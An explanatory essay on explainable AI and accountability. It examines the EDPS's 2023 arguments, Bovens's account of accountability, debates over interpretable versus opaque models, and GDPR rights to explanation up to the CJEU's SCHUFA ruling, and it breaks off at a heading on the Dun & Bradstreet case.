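# Explainable AI, Accountability and the Need for Human Judgement: The European Data Protection Supervisor's Case

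## The European Data Protection Supervisor's argument for explainable AI

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers methods and systems that aim to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's outputs. It attracts interest because many modern AI systems are black boxes. They turn data into a score, ranking or recommendation, but people cannot follow how, sometimes not even the engineers who built them. This matters most when the output helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment.

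The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the European Union's institutions, took up explainable AI in 2023. It holds that explanations can make AI systems more transparent, and the organisations behind them more accountable, but only in combination with human intelligence. Leonardo Cervera Navas, then a director at the EDPS and now its Secretary-General, made this argument most concisely in a June 2023 blog post, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence needs Human Intelligence*.

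### The EDPS and the standing of its texts

The EDPS supervises how EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies handle personal data, including the European Commission and police and border agencies such as Europol and Frontex. National authorities, not the EDPS, supervise banks, hospitals and private employers in the member states under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. The EDPS works under a parallel law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), that law allows it to warn or admonish an institution, order it to comply with a person's request, ban a processing operation temporarily or permanently, impose fines, and refer a case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Wojciech Wiewiórowski has been the Supervisor since December 2019. The EDPS's website now describes it as the Union's data protection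 and AI authority, because it also has supervisory tasks under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

Orders, bans and fines from the EDPS bind the institutions that receive them, but its opinions on draft laws are advice that legislators may decline. It issued 116 such opinions and comments in 2023. In one from 2026, the EDPS could only recommend that legislators clarify its power to order compliance when it finds an infringement, as The Brussels Times reported in *Proposed data reforms risk gaps in enforcement, warns EU watchdog*.

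TechDispatch reports have even less authority. In them, EDPS staff describe a technology and give a preliminary view of its effects on privacy. Speeches and blog posts are the signed opinions of the people who give or write them. Everything the EDPS published specifically on XAI in 2023 was a TechDispatch report, a speech or a blog post. None of these creates a duty to explain anything. Such duties come from legislation, so the EDPS's case for XAI depends on the reasons it gives.

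### Who wants reasons, and for what

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model nobody can interpret, and refuses one. The applicant wants to know whether the bank had her income wrong, whether she has grounds to contest the refusal, or which debt to pay off before she tries again. The caseworker who signs the letter needs to know whether to follow the score, especially when the file contains something the model had no data on. A regulator reviewing thousands of refusals needs to know whether the model relies on information the bank may not lawfully use.

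One explanation rarely serves every audience. "Your debts are high for your income" may satisfy a loan applicant but is nearly useless to an inspector. In his *ENISA Annual Privacy Forum* speech, given at a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency, Wiewiórowski (2023) argued that AI developers should be treated like manufacturers. A manufacturer must tell customers how its product affects them but need not publish how it makes the product, while the competent authorities are entitled to the full details. He added that individuals' fundamental rights prevail if they clash with intellectual property.

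The speech also gives a good example of what an explanation might reveal. A job applicant who speaks French, German, English and Arabic receives lower-ranked offers than an equally skilled applicant who does not speak Arabic. Finding out which features produced that result would help developers trace the bias. Wiewiórowski also saw a privacy advantage. He feared that a legal duty to detect bias could push developers into processing large datasets on ethnic origin or gender solely for that purpose, and he suggested that XAI might sometimes offer an alternative. But even if an explanation points to "Arabic", somebody still has to recognise that the language skill may be a proxy for ethnic origin and decide that the difference in treatment is unjustified.

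### The basic terms

Writers on XAI use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability loosely. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, a reference entry on two ways of obtaining explanations, calls precise definitions of them elusive, partly because they vary from one field to another. The definitions below apply throughout, with the bank loan as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
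|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The availability of information about a system, including its purpose, data, design, testing and use | The bank publishes what its model is for and what kinds of data it uses |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a person can follow how a model works from the model itself | A loan officer can work out the score by hand from a one-page table |
| Explainability | The degree to which someone can give reasons for a model's output in terms its audience understands | The bank can tell an applicant in plain words why her score was low |
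| Accountability | A relation in which someone must justify their conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences | The bank defends its refusals before an authority that can fine it |
| Automated decision-making (ADM) | The making of decisions about people by a system, with little or no human involvement | Software rejects an online application in seconds and nobody looks at it |
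| Decision-support system | A system that recommends while a person formally decides | Software proposes a refusal and an employee signs it |
| Affected person | The individual whom a decision concerns; in data protection law, the data subject | The loan applicant |
| Controller | The organisation that determines why and how to process personal data and answers for it in law | The bank, even if it bought the model from a supplier |
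| Operator | The person with the task of supervising a system and, where necessary, intervening | The employee who reviews proposed refusals |
| Interpretable model | A model simple enough for a person to read directly | Ten points for steady work, minus five for each missed payment |
| Post-hoc explanation | An explanation that a separate method produces after the fact for a given model | A second program probes the bank's model and estimates what drives its scores |
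| Feature attribution | A post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the output | Debt accounts for most of the low score, short employment for the rest |
| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change | With 200 euros less in monthly repayments, the bank would have approved the loan |
| Faithfulness | The degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output | An explanation that names debt is unfaithful if the applicant's postcode drove the refusal |
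| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | The employee signs every proposed refusal unread |
| Human oversight | The active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene | A trained reviewer checks refusals and can reverse them |

### The argument in six premises

The blog post grew out of a workshop on XAI held on 31 May 2023, the day before Wiewiórowski's speech. The EDPS ran it through its Internet Privacy Engineering Network (IPEN), a forum it founded in 2014 to bring engineers and data protection specialists together. The co-organiser was INRIA, the French national research institute for digital science, and according to the EDPS's *Data Protection Notice* (2023) people could attend at INRIA's premises or online. Three panels brought in speakers from universities, public authorities and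 companies. Cervera Navas chaired the event and wrote the post as a report on the day, so he did not set it out as a formal argument. Put in order, his claims come to this:

1. Opaque AI systems take part in decisions about people.
2. Accountability for those decisions needs someone able to understand and check them.
3. XAI can supply reasons for the decisions.
4. Reasons help only if they are true, simple and fitted to their audience.
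5. Giving reasons carries risks.
6. People must therefore design, evaluate and use the explanations.

Cervera Navas opens with the modest claim that modern AI models "often" work as black boxes, and he names recruiters and healthcare providers among those who rely on AI for decisions about individuals. He gives no figures on how common this is. The EDPS does not supervise most of the organisations he has in mind, so the post reads more as a contribution to a general debate than as guidance to the bodies the EDPS supervises.

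The argument depends more on the step from opacity to accountability, but gives less support for it. Cervera Navas never defines accountability, and he treats transparency, accountability and trust as joint results of having clear information about a system. This is partly plausible, since a bank that cannot say why it refused a customer will struggle to justify the refusal. But a regulator can hold a bank to account for some things without understanding the model, for instance by comparing refusal rates between groups. And a clear explanation changes little if the person who receives it has no power to demand a different decision. Wiewiórowski came closer to addressing this gap when he insisted that developers and users must answer to the authorities and be able to show that their tools for data protection rights work.

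Cervera Navas is hopeful but cautious about what XAI can deliver. He writes that an XAI system "should" explain what it did, what will happen next and what information went into the decision. Users would then help make or verify the decision rather than simply rely on the system. XAI "could" then increase accountability when coupled with human cognition. He is describing the technology's purpose and does not cite a system that already achieves it.

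The Supervisor insists that explanations be understandable to more than a handful of experts. Providers must explain a system's behaviour clearly, concisely and with "truthful and sincere simplicity", so that the organisations using the system understand it too. An agency that buys an AI tool has to assess the risks to the people whose data it processes, and it cannot do so if the supplier's account of the tool is unintelligible.

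Explanations of complicated models are hard to make both simple and true. If a model combines several hundred inputs, and the effect of each depends on the others, any one-sentence explanation leaves out most of the calculation. Whether the omission is harmless depends on who is asking. An applicant may lose nothing by not hearing about the three-hundredth input, unless it changed the outcome of her case. Cervera Navas acknowledges that it is hard to make AI understandable to everyone without losing predictive accuracy, but that concerns the choice of model. A short explanation of a complicated model leaves out much of the calculation even when no accuracy is lost.

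The risks Wiewiórowski lists came largely from the workshop's participants. Explanations may be subjective or depend on context, and people's cultural backgrounds may affect how they interpret them. Explanations may also reveal personal information or commercially sensitive details about how a model works, and people who know too much about the logic of a decision may exploit it. He does not estimate how likely any of these risks are. His division between what the public learns and what authorities learn would reduce the exposure of trade secrets. It would protect privacy less, because an explanation addressed to one applicant can still disclose something about other people.

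The most serious risk listed is that an explanation may become "convincing rather than informative". The other risks are drawbacks of explaining that an organisation can weigh against the benefits, but a convincing, uninformative explanation removes the benefits. A caseworker who reads a plausible but false reason may stop looking for the real one, whereas with no explanation she would at least know that she had none.

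These points partly support the conclusion that people must design, evaluate and use explanations. Somebody has to decide which audience an explanation is for, whether it is simple enough, and whether the risk of disclosure is acceptable, and these decisions depend on purposes that do not come from the model. But the points do not establish that everyone close to the system is suited to the task, or that people will do it well.

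### Two jobs for people

When Cervera Navas writes that XAI needs humans, he means two groups of people but does not separate them. One group builds and evaluates explanations. He calls for experts in computer science, cognitive psychology, human-computer interaction and ethics to develop methods, standards and safeguards together, and he wants evaluation to focus more on people than on technology. In practice, that means showing an explanation to the caseworkers or applicants who will have to use it and finding out what they understand. This work can take place before an organisation puts the system into service, while there is time to repeat tests and discard methods that fail.

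The other group, users who would play "an integral part in making, or verifying, a decision", uses explanations to verify decisions. A caseworker in this position handles one file at a time, often under pressure, and relies on whatever explanation the builders have given her.

The distinction matters because builders and caseworkers fail in different ways, and good work by one group does not make up for bad work by the other. If the builders choose a method that produces false reasons, every caseworker will receive them and few will be able to detect the fault. If the builders do well but the caseworkers have no time to read the explanations, the explanations go unused. A finding that users like or understand an explanation is evidence about the builders' work, but it does not show that anyone has used the explanation to catch a wrong decision.

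A story from Wiewiórowski's speech shows that checking an AI's output can depend on already knowing the facts. He had asked ChatGPT about colleagues at the EDPS and read that a deputy head of unit had been promoted, and then that one of the heads of unit was the European Data Protection Supervisor, which is his own post. He became suspicious because he is informed of promotions at the institution, not because he had an explanation of how the model worked. A caseworker looking at a stranger's credit score usually has no such independent knowledge.

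Near the end of the post, Cervera Navas remarks that all human beings, "even the clever ones", become somehow vulnerable before powerful AI systems. He concludes that societies must shape AI to human needs and enforce the existing law. The remark also gives a reason to doubt the people his proposal relies on to check these systems, since they are vulnerable too. By 2025 the EDPS was treating this as a known problem. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists as a myth the belief that automation leaves human judgement unaffected.

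### What XAI should explain, and to whom

The EDPS used the results of the workshop for a longer publication, TechDispatch 2/2023, which appeared on 16 November 2023. The *TechDispatch on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* defines XAI as an AI system's ability to explain its actions and decisions in a way that people can readily follow. The central goal is to make the behaviour of such systems understandable by revealing the mechanisms behind their decisions.

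In the blog post, Cervera Navas wanted to know what a system did, what comes next and what information it used. A bank could answer all of that, and even list all the data in an applicant's file, without anyone there knowing how the model combined those data into a score. An account of the mechanism would also have to explain that step. It would help a regulator who wants to know how the model will treat future applicants, but it is much harder to put into plain words for an applicant.

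In the same text, the EDPS complains that many efforts at explainability produce explanations suited mainly to AI researchers and neglect the needs of the intended users. A chart of numerical weights for forty variables may help an engineer find a fault in a model, but it is of little use to a refused applicant deciding what to do next. Researchers who write for one another also decide, by default, what counts as a satisfactory explanation, although they seldom have to act on it. *Explainable AI in education*, a report that takes its definition of XAI from the TechDispatch, notes that the search for explanations was for a long time mainly a technical matter for developers, who wanted reliable results that end users would accept.

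Two weeks after publication, the EDPS took the subject to the data protection officers of the EU institutions, the in-house staff who advise each institution on compliance. Their network had 70 people in 2022, according to the EDPS's *Blog*. The agenda for their meeting in Strasbourg on 30 November (EDPS, 2023) includes a session on generative and explainable AI and lists Vítor Bernardo of the EDPS among the speakers. Bernardo's slides, *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), present a decision tree as a model that people can read for themselves and LIME, a widely used feature-attribution method, as an example of post-hoc explanation. The next slide is headed "Post hoc explanations: not a silver bullet". The slides then cover the risks of XAI and the importance of the human factor, and end with questions that officers could use to assess a system's transparency.

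The later texts focus less on the promise of explanations and more on the conditions around them. In its November 2025 guidance on risk management, the EDPS (2025) treats interpretability and explainability as concerns that "condition compliance" with data protection principles. In its September 2025 TechDispatch on human oversight, as summarised in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, it warns that operators may lack the independence, expertise or confidence to challenge a system's recommendations.

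## How explanation relates to transparency and accountability

Whether accountability needs explanation depends on what accountability is. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, defines it precisely enough to test Cervera Navas's claim. He was writing about the EU's institutions, not AI, and complained that people used the word for almost anything good about a government, including openness, efficiency and fairness. This made it very hard to establish whether a particular official was accountable.

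### Accountability as a relationship

Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The relationship counts as accountability only if the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Usually the actor first informs the forum, which then questions the account and finally judges it.

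Besides being fined, an actor can face consequences such as a minister having to resign or an official losing their reputation on television. Although ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions, they can be very effective in securing redress, and parliaments sometimes act on their findings. But some consequence has to be possible, because otherwise, Bovens argues, the actor is only supplying information without any commitment.

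He also explains why transparency is not enough. Open records may give a forum the information it needs, but nobody in particular has to examine them. A bank could publish eighty pages about its credit model and never be asked about it.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organisation. Cervera Navas seems to mean something closer to the virtue. A bank that volunteers explanations may deserve credit for openness even if it is not answerable to anyone.

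Data protection law has its own accountability principle. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) stress in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that under the GDPR, the controller is responsible for complying with the data protection principles and must be able to demonstrate that it does. The burden of proof is therefore on the controller, but much of that proof does not involve explaining individual outputs. Lazcoz and de Hert look mainly to data protection impact assessments, in which a controller analyses the risks of its processing. They want controllers to use these assessments to show that the people who intervene in automated decisions have a meaningful role.

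### What an XAI output contributes

Suppose the bank that refused the loan applicant has to answer to a supervisory authority. An XAI method applied to the bank's model produces a feature attribution for her low score. The table compares this output with each of Bovens's conditions.

| Condition | In the loan case | What the XAI output contributes |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The bank and the authority | Nothing; legislation sets up the relationship |
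| An obligation | The bank must respond when the authority writes | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | The bank says why it refused and why the refusal was right | Part of the explanation: which inputs lowered the score |
| The actor's own conduct | The bank chose the model, set the pass mark and sent the letter | An account of the model's behaviour only |
| Questions | The authority asks whether postcodes affected the score | Material for questions, and sometimes a way to test the answers |
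| Judgement | The authority finds the refusal lawful or unlawful | Evidence, but no standard to judge it by |
| Consequences | The authority fines the bank or orders it to reconsider | Nothing |

It is easy to confuse the model's behaviour with the bank's conduct. Suppose the applicant scored 570 and the bank refuses everyone below 600. The attribution may correctly show that debt accounts for most of her low score. If the bank had set the pass mark at 550, she would have received the loan with the same score and the same attribution. Analysing the model cannot justify the pass mark, so the bank has to give its own reasons for it.

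An attribution also does not identify who did what. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders struggle to establish who should answer for it. A supplier may have built a credit model, a manager bought it and a caseworker signed the letter. One solution Bovens describes is to hold the organisation itself to account, and data protection law does much the same by making the controller answerable.

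The controller still needs to know something about its own system. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) cites a finding by the Netherlands Court of Auditors that ministries which had outsourced their algorithms knew little about them. When the auditors asked about quality, the responsible minister referred them to the supplier. Such a ministry can be the legally accountable actor but have almost nothing to tell the forum.

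### Four hard cases

Suppose the bank publishes its source code and nobody can follow it. This provides some transparency, but less than it seems, because the code of a machine-learning system may show how engineers trained the model without containing the rule it learned. That rule is stored in numerical weights, which may number in the millions. Publication provides no explainability, because nobody, including the bank, can use the code to give reasons for a decision. Nor does it create accountability by itself, because it does not oblige the bank to answer to anyone about the code. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, an article on whether transparency can restore accountability, lists this limited gain in answerability among the objections to full disclosure.

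Publishing a model's code can still help a forum begin an inquiry. Busuioc and her co-authors point out that journalists and researchers often act as "fire alarms", finding problems that courts, parliaments or regulators then take up. An applicant may be unable to read the code, but a university group might find a fault in it and alert the authority. When a company keeps its model secret, researchers have to guess from the outside how it works.

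Now suppose the bank gives the applicant a clear and true explanation, but no court, authority or complaints office will hear her case. The bank tells her that her monthly repayments are too high for her income. The decision is explainable but only slightly transparent, since she knows nothing about the model's data or testing. The explanation is useful if she wants to pay off a debt and apply again. If she thinks the bank's limit on repayments is unfair, the explanation does not help her challenge it, because there is no accountability and the bank does not have to defend the limit to anyone.

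This case worries legal scholars. In *Get Your Act Together*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) discuss a warning by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale about the "illusion of a legal right". The danger is that the law will permit poor automated decisions as long as people receive some explanation, even one they cannot use to challenge the outcome. Even without an individual appeal, however, the bank is accountable to a regulator if that regulator regularly reviews its refusals and can penalise it, although the applicant still has no say.

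The situation is reversed if the bank uses a simple scoring rule but keeps it secret. The model is interpretable and the bank could easily give reasons, but the model is not transparent to the public. Accountability then depends on the forum's powers. An authority that can demand the rule, question the bank about it and impose a penalty can hold the bank to account without publishing anything. Wiewiórowski's comparison with manufacturers assumes this kind of arrangement.

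New XAI methods would not make the bank less secretive. COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US criminal justice to estimate whether someone will reoffend, is a real example of such secrecy. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it was racially biased. Journalists and computer scientists have since reconstructed parts of it, but according to Busuioc and her co-authors, the model's secrecy still prevents outsiders from telling whether it is biased. Even a simple formula is hard for outsiders to check if the company keeps it secret.

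The last case is an opaque system that independent auditors have tested thoroughly. They submit pairs of applications that differ in a single fact, compare refusal rates between groups, and check how many approved borrowers repaid. If they publish their methods and results, the system's testing and performance are fairly transparent, although its mechanism remains hidden. The system is not explainable, because nobody can say why the model gave a particular applicant a low score.

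Accountability is still possible. The bank has to justify using the system, the auditors can challenge the bank's answers, and an authority can order the bank to stop using it. The auditors may need that authority's support because, as Bovens observes, many audit bodies can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them.

The audited system shows that the EDPS's premise is too broad. An accountable actor always has to explain its own conduct, which here includes its reasons for relying on the model, but it does not always have to explain how the model reached an individual output. An explanation of the output becomes hard to avoid when the forum is reviewing an individual decision, for instance because the applicant claims that the bank treated her unlawfully. An audit that finds no general difference between groups cannot establish whether her own refusal was based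 on a mistake.

### Transparency reduced to explanation

Busuioc and her co-authors go further and argue that the emphasis on explanation can make accountability harder. They distinguish between disclosure, where outsiders get the documents, data or code and draw their own conclusions, and communication, where the organisation describes what it has done and decides what to include. As an example from outside AI, they cite the European Central Bank, which responded to pressure to become more open by arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. In their view, this allowed the bank to keep control over what it revealed.

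*Explainable AI, Accountability and the Need for Human Judgement* treats explainable AI (XAI) as a form of communication. Typically, a second model approximates the black box and produces an account of it. The supplier of the black box often provides the second model too, and has an interest in what the account reveals. No outsider has to verify the account, and the original system can remain secret. People may feel that they understand the system better while having fewer ways to check it.

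Explanations of a model's outputs also leave out many earlier choices, such as whether to use a model, what to use it for and which data to select. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much can depend on those choices. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the authorities placed thousands of children in foster care. Officials reportedly justified decisions by citing the algorithm's output.

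One of these families might have learned from an XAI method that nationality had raised its risk score. That would have been valuable, but the family would still not have known who gave the model such data, or why. The Dutch data protection authority's 2020 investigation dealt with the tax authorities' processing of applicants' nationality, and a parliamentary committee held its own inquiry. In both cases, a forum examined the conduct of an actor, as in Bovens's definition.

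Gyevnar and colleagues similarly observe that XAI researchers tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while the law treats it as a quality of the relations between a system and its users, developers, owners and wider society, and values it for what it helps people achieve. They also distinguish trustworthiness, which gives users good reasons to accept an output, from accountability, which lets them assign blame when the output is wrong. An explanation designed to win a user's confidence may therefore be of little help to someone who has to establish fault.

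Busuioc and colleagues want public authorities to be clearly required to disclose information about the high-risk systems they use. Authorities could require suppliers to give up commercial secrecy as a condition of sale, and they could choose interpretable models where these perform well enough. The article concerns the draft AI Act, which legislators later amended, so its criticisms of individual provisions may not apply to the final law.

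Disclosure and communication also differ less in practice than the article sometimes suggests. Few citizens can use a set of training data, and most will learn about it from a journalist or researcher, who also selects and simplifies. But several researchers with the same data can contradict one another, and a regulator can check who is right. If the supplier's explanation is the only information available, nobody can contradict it with much authority. This is a good reason to require outside access to the data as well as explanations.

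Wiewiórowski partly answers the criticism, because he wants authorities to have the full details. Authorities would still have difficulty finding out where to look. Under the draft Act, market surveillance authorities could obtain training data and, on a reasoned request, source code. But affected people had no way to complain to them, and the authorities depended largely on suppliers to report faults. Confidentiality rules also limited what they could pass on to journalists, parliaments or other regulators. The draft gave the EDPS this supervisory role for AI systems in the EU's own institutions.

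### Reliability as a substitute

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of something close to an opaque but well-tested system in medicine. He argued that doctors routinely rely on treatments that nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

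London concludes that choosing an interpretable system over an opaque one that diagnoses patients more accurately puts patients at risk, unless the interpretable one brings some other benefit. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". But he wants hospitals to use each system only for tasks on which researchers have validated it, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards, rather than rely on a supplier's assurances.

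London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating reflected the data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the ratings to decide who could go without intensive care would have endangered those patients. Critics take this as evidence that doctors need to see how a model works. London concludes that a hospital must be clear about what a model predicts and must not use it for anything else. His answer is reasonable once someone has noticed the problem with asthma, but testers look for the faults they can think of, and an interpretable model can reveal one that nobody expected.

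*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to London and others, argues that an accurate system does not necessarily benefit patients. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor responds to it properly, and doctors may ignore or misuse a system they do not understand. According to the paper, there is little evidence that even the most accurate systems have improved patients' health. Some doctors also want something other than maximum accuracy. In one study the paper cites, some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves.

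The reply criticises post-hoc explanations because they only approximate the black box and often leave out too much to help a doctor who disagrees with the output. It is therefore mainly a defence of interpretable models, not of every kind of XAI.

London's own test could settle part of this disagreement. If doctors ignore an accurate black box, a trial that measures patients' outcomes should show the lack of benefit, and a less accurate but interpretable system could do better. Until such trials exist, both sides are guessing how doctors will behave.

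Good trial results would help a hospital account for its decision to introduce a system, but they would not show whether a doctor was right to follow it for a patient whose symptoms suggested a different conclusion. The argument also applies poorly to lending, because it depends on measurable outcomes. A bank can see which borrowers failed to repay, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its model may also be accurate but rely on information the law forbids the bank to use.

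### Are people any easier to understand?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics ask more of AI than any human decision-maker could deliver. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan, but they may not be why she refused it. She may have formed an impression in the first few seconds, perhaps from the applicant's clothes, and afterwards come up with a better reason that she sincerely believes. People generally accept such reasons without asking how her brain produced them.

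In their article, Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation of automated decisions but dispute how detailed it should be. They think explanations of AI should be about as detailed as the ones people give for important decisions, which usually cover the one or two factors that mattered most and why. They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in certain safety-critical areas, even at the expense of its power and accuracy. They argue that such a rule could keep the best systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

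Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes psychological research on why people apply different standards to algorithms and to other people. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues suggest that people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions. If so, the difference in standards is partly due to that mistaken belief, but this does not show whether people ask too much of algorithms or too little of judges, recruiters and doctors.

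Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human decision-makers are opaque but denies that this excuses opaque AI. He argues that human opacity is stable and similar across people, while AI systems differ in their data, goals and design and change quickly, so they may go wrong in new ways. One of his examples, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, has little relevance to credit scoring. He also exaggerates how uniform people are, since two loan officers can disagree about the same file. His point about discrimination is more persuasive. A manager may recognise an officer's preference for well-dressed applicants, but she is much less likely to notice that a model penalises a combination of postcode, telephone and time of application.

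Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They give two arguments for it and specify two kinds of situations that call for more transparency from algorithms.

Bovens's definition of accountability suggests comparing the arrangements around a person and a model, whereas much of this debate compares the human mind with the model itself. A manager can ask a loan officer follow-up questions, overrule her or discipline her. A model cannot answer for its conduct, so a bank that replaces the loan officer with one has to provide someone else who can answer for the loan decisions.

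Gyevnar and his co-authors avoid the double standard by drawing on the principle that if the bank owed applicants reasons when its employees made the decisions, it still owes them reasons after it automates those decisions. It may even be able to offer a better check than before, because it can run the same application through the model twice with only the postcode changed, while a loan officer would remember the application from the first time.

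## What European law entitles a person to have explained

When software alone refuses someone a loan, EU law entitles them to an explanation. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but none of its articles contains the words "right to explanation", and lawyers disagreed for years over whether it created one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, settled the main point in February 2025.

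### The text of the GDPR

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, she can at least demand that a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

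Recital 71 of the GDPR lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions. Its examples of such decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU law, in which the legislators set out their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

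Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR entitle a person to information about how her data are used. Article 13 applies when a controller collects the data from her, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Article 15 lets her ask for information later. For automated decisions, all three require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. A bank gives a loan applicant its Article 13 notice before anyone has scored her, so the notice can only describe the system in general. She can make an Article 15 request after the bank has refused the loan, when there is a particular result to explain.

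The EU's own institutions have almost the same duties under Regulation 2018/1725 as other organisations have under the GDPR. Articles 15 to 17 cover information and access, Article 24 covers automated decisions, and Recital 43 mentions an explanation. One difference is that only EU law, not national law, can authorise an institution to automate a decision. Under the regulation's recitals, courts should interpret the two laws alike where they follow the same principles, so GDPR judgments also matter to the bodies the EDPS supervises.

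### The dispute of 2017

In a 2017 article whose title begins *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR required only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of how it reached a particular decision.

They pointed out that Recital 71 is not binding, and that legislators had discussed putting a right to explanation into the article on automated decisions but left it out. They also argued that "the logic involved" in Article 13 cannot refer to the reasons for a decision, because that article requires information to be given before any decision exists. Article 15 uses the same words, and they saw no basis for reading them more broadly there. They concluded that only a "right to be informed" remained. On this reading, a bank could send every refused applicant the same standard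 paragraph.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They put more weight on the word "meaningful" than on the missing phrase. Information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and they proposed that it should at least let her exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. For example, an applicant who does not know why the bank refused her would struggle to identify what was wrong with the refusal.

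Selbst and Powles also doubted that general and particular explanations are so different. Someone who knows exactly how a model works and which data went into it can work out why it produced a given result. This is true of a short scoring table, but it is of little help to an applicant whose bank uses two sentences to describe a model with several hundred inputs. For her, the distinction that Wachter and her co-authors drew still matters.

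### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The CJEU did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023, in a case that Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as its first opportunity to do so. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that provides businesses with information about consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate, for instance, how likely she is to repay a loan.

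A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its methods. It refused to reveal which factors it had taken into account and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

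OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In this procedure, the CJEU interprets the law and the national court then decides the case.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. The CJEU considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term it read broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, the decision must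 significantly affect the person. This condition was also met because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

In the CJEU's view, a narrower reading of "decision" would have left a gap in applicants' legal protection. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, so it would not have owed OQ any information about the logic of its scoring. The bank might have owed her that information but generally would not have had it.

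The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The only possible basis for one in German law was a provision on scoring in the federal data protection act, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

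The judgment makes it harder to escape Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software proposes. But the judges set no threshold for how heavily someone must rely on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is covered, while one whose caseworkers often depart from the score may not be. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner saw consequences beyond credit agencies. On the day of the judgment, he observed that organisations often use AI systems in a similar way, to prepare decisions.

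Treating the score as a decision also means that the credit agency has to explain it. The agency can tell an applicant why she scored 570, but it cannot justify the minimum score the bank requires. She can also ask the bank for information if its refusal was fully automated. Otherwise, the SCHUFA judgment helps her get an explanation of the score but not of the bank's refusal.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

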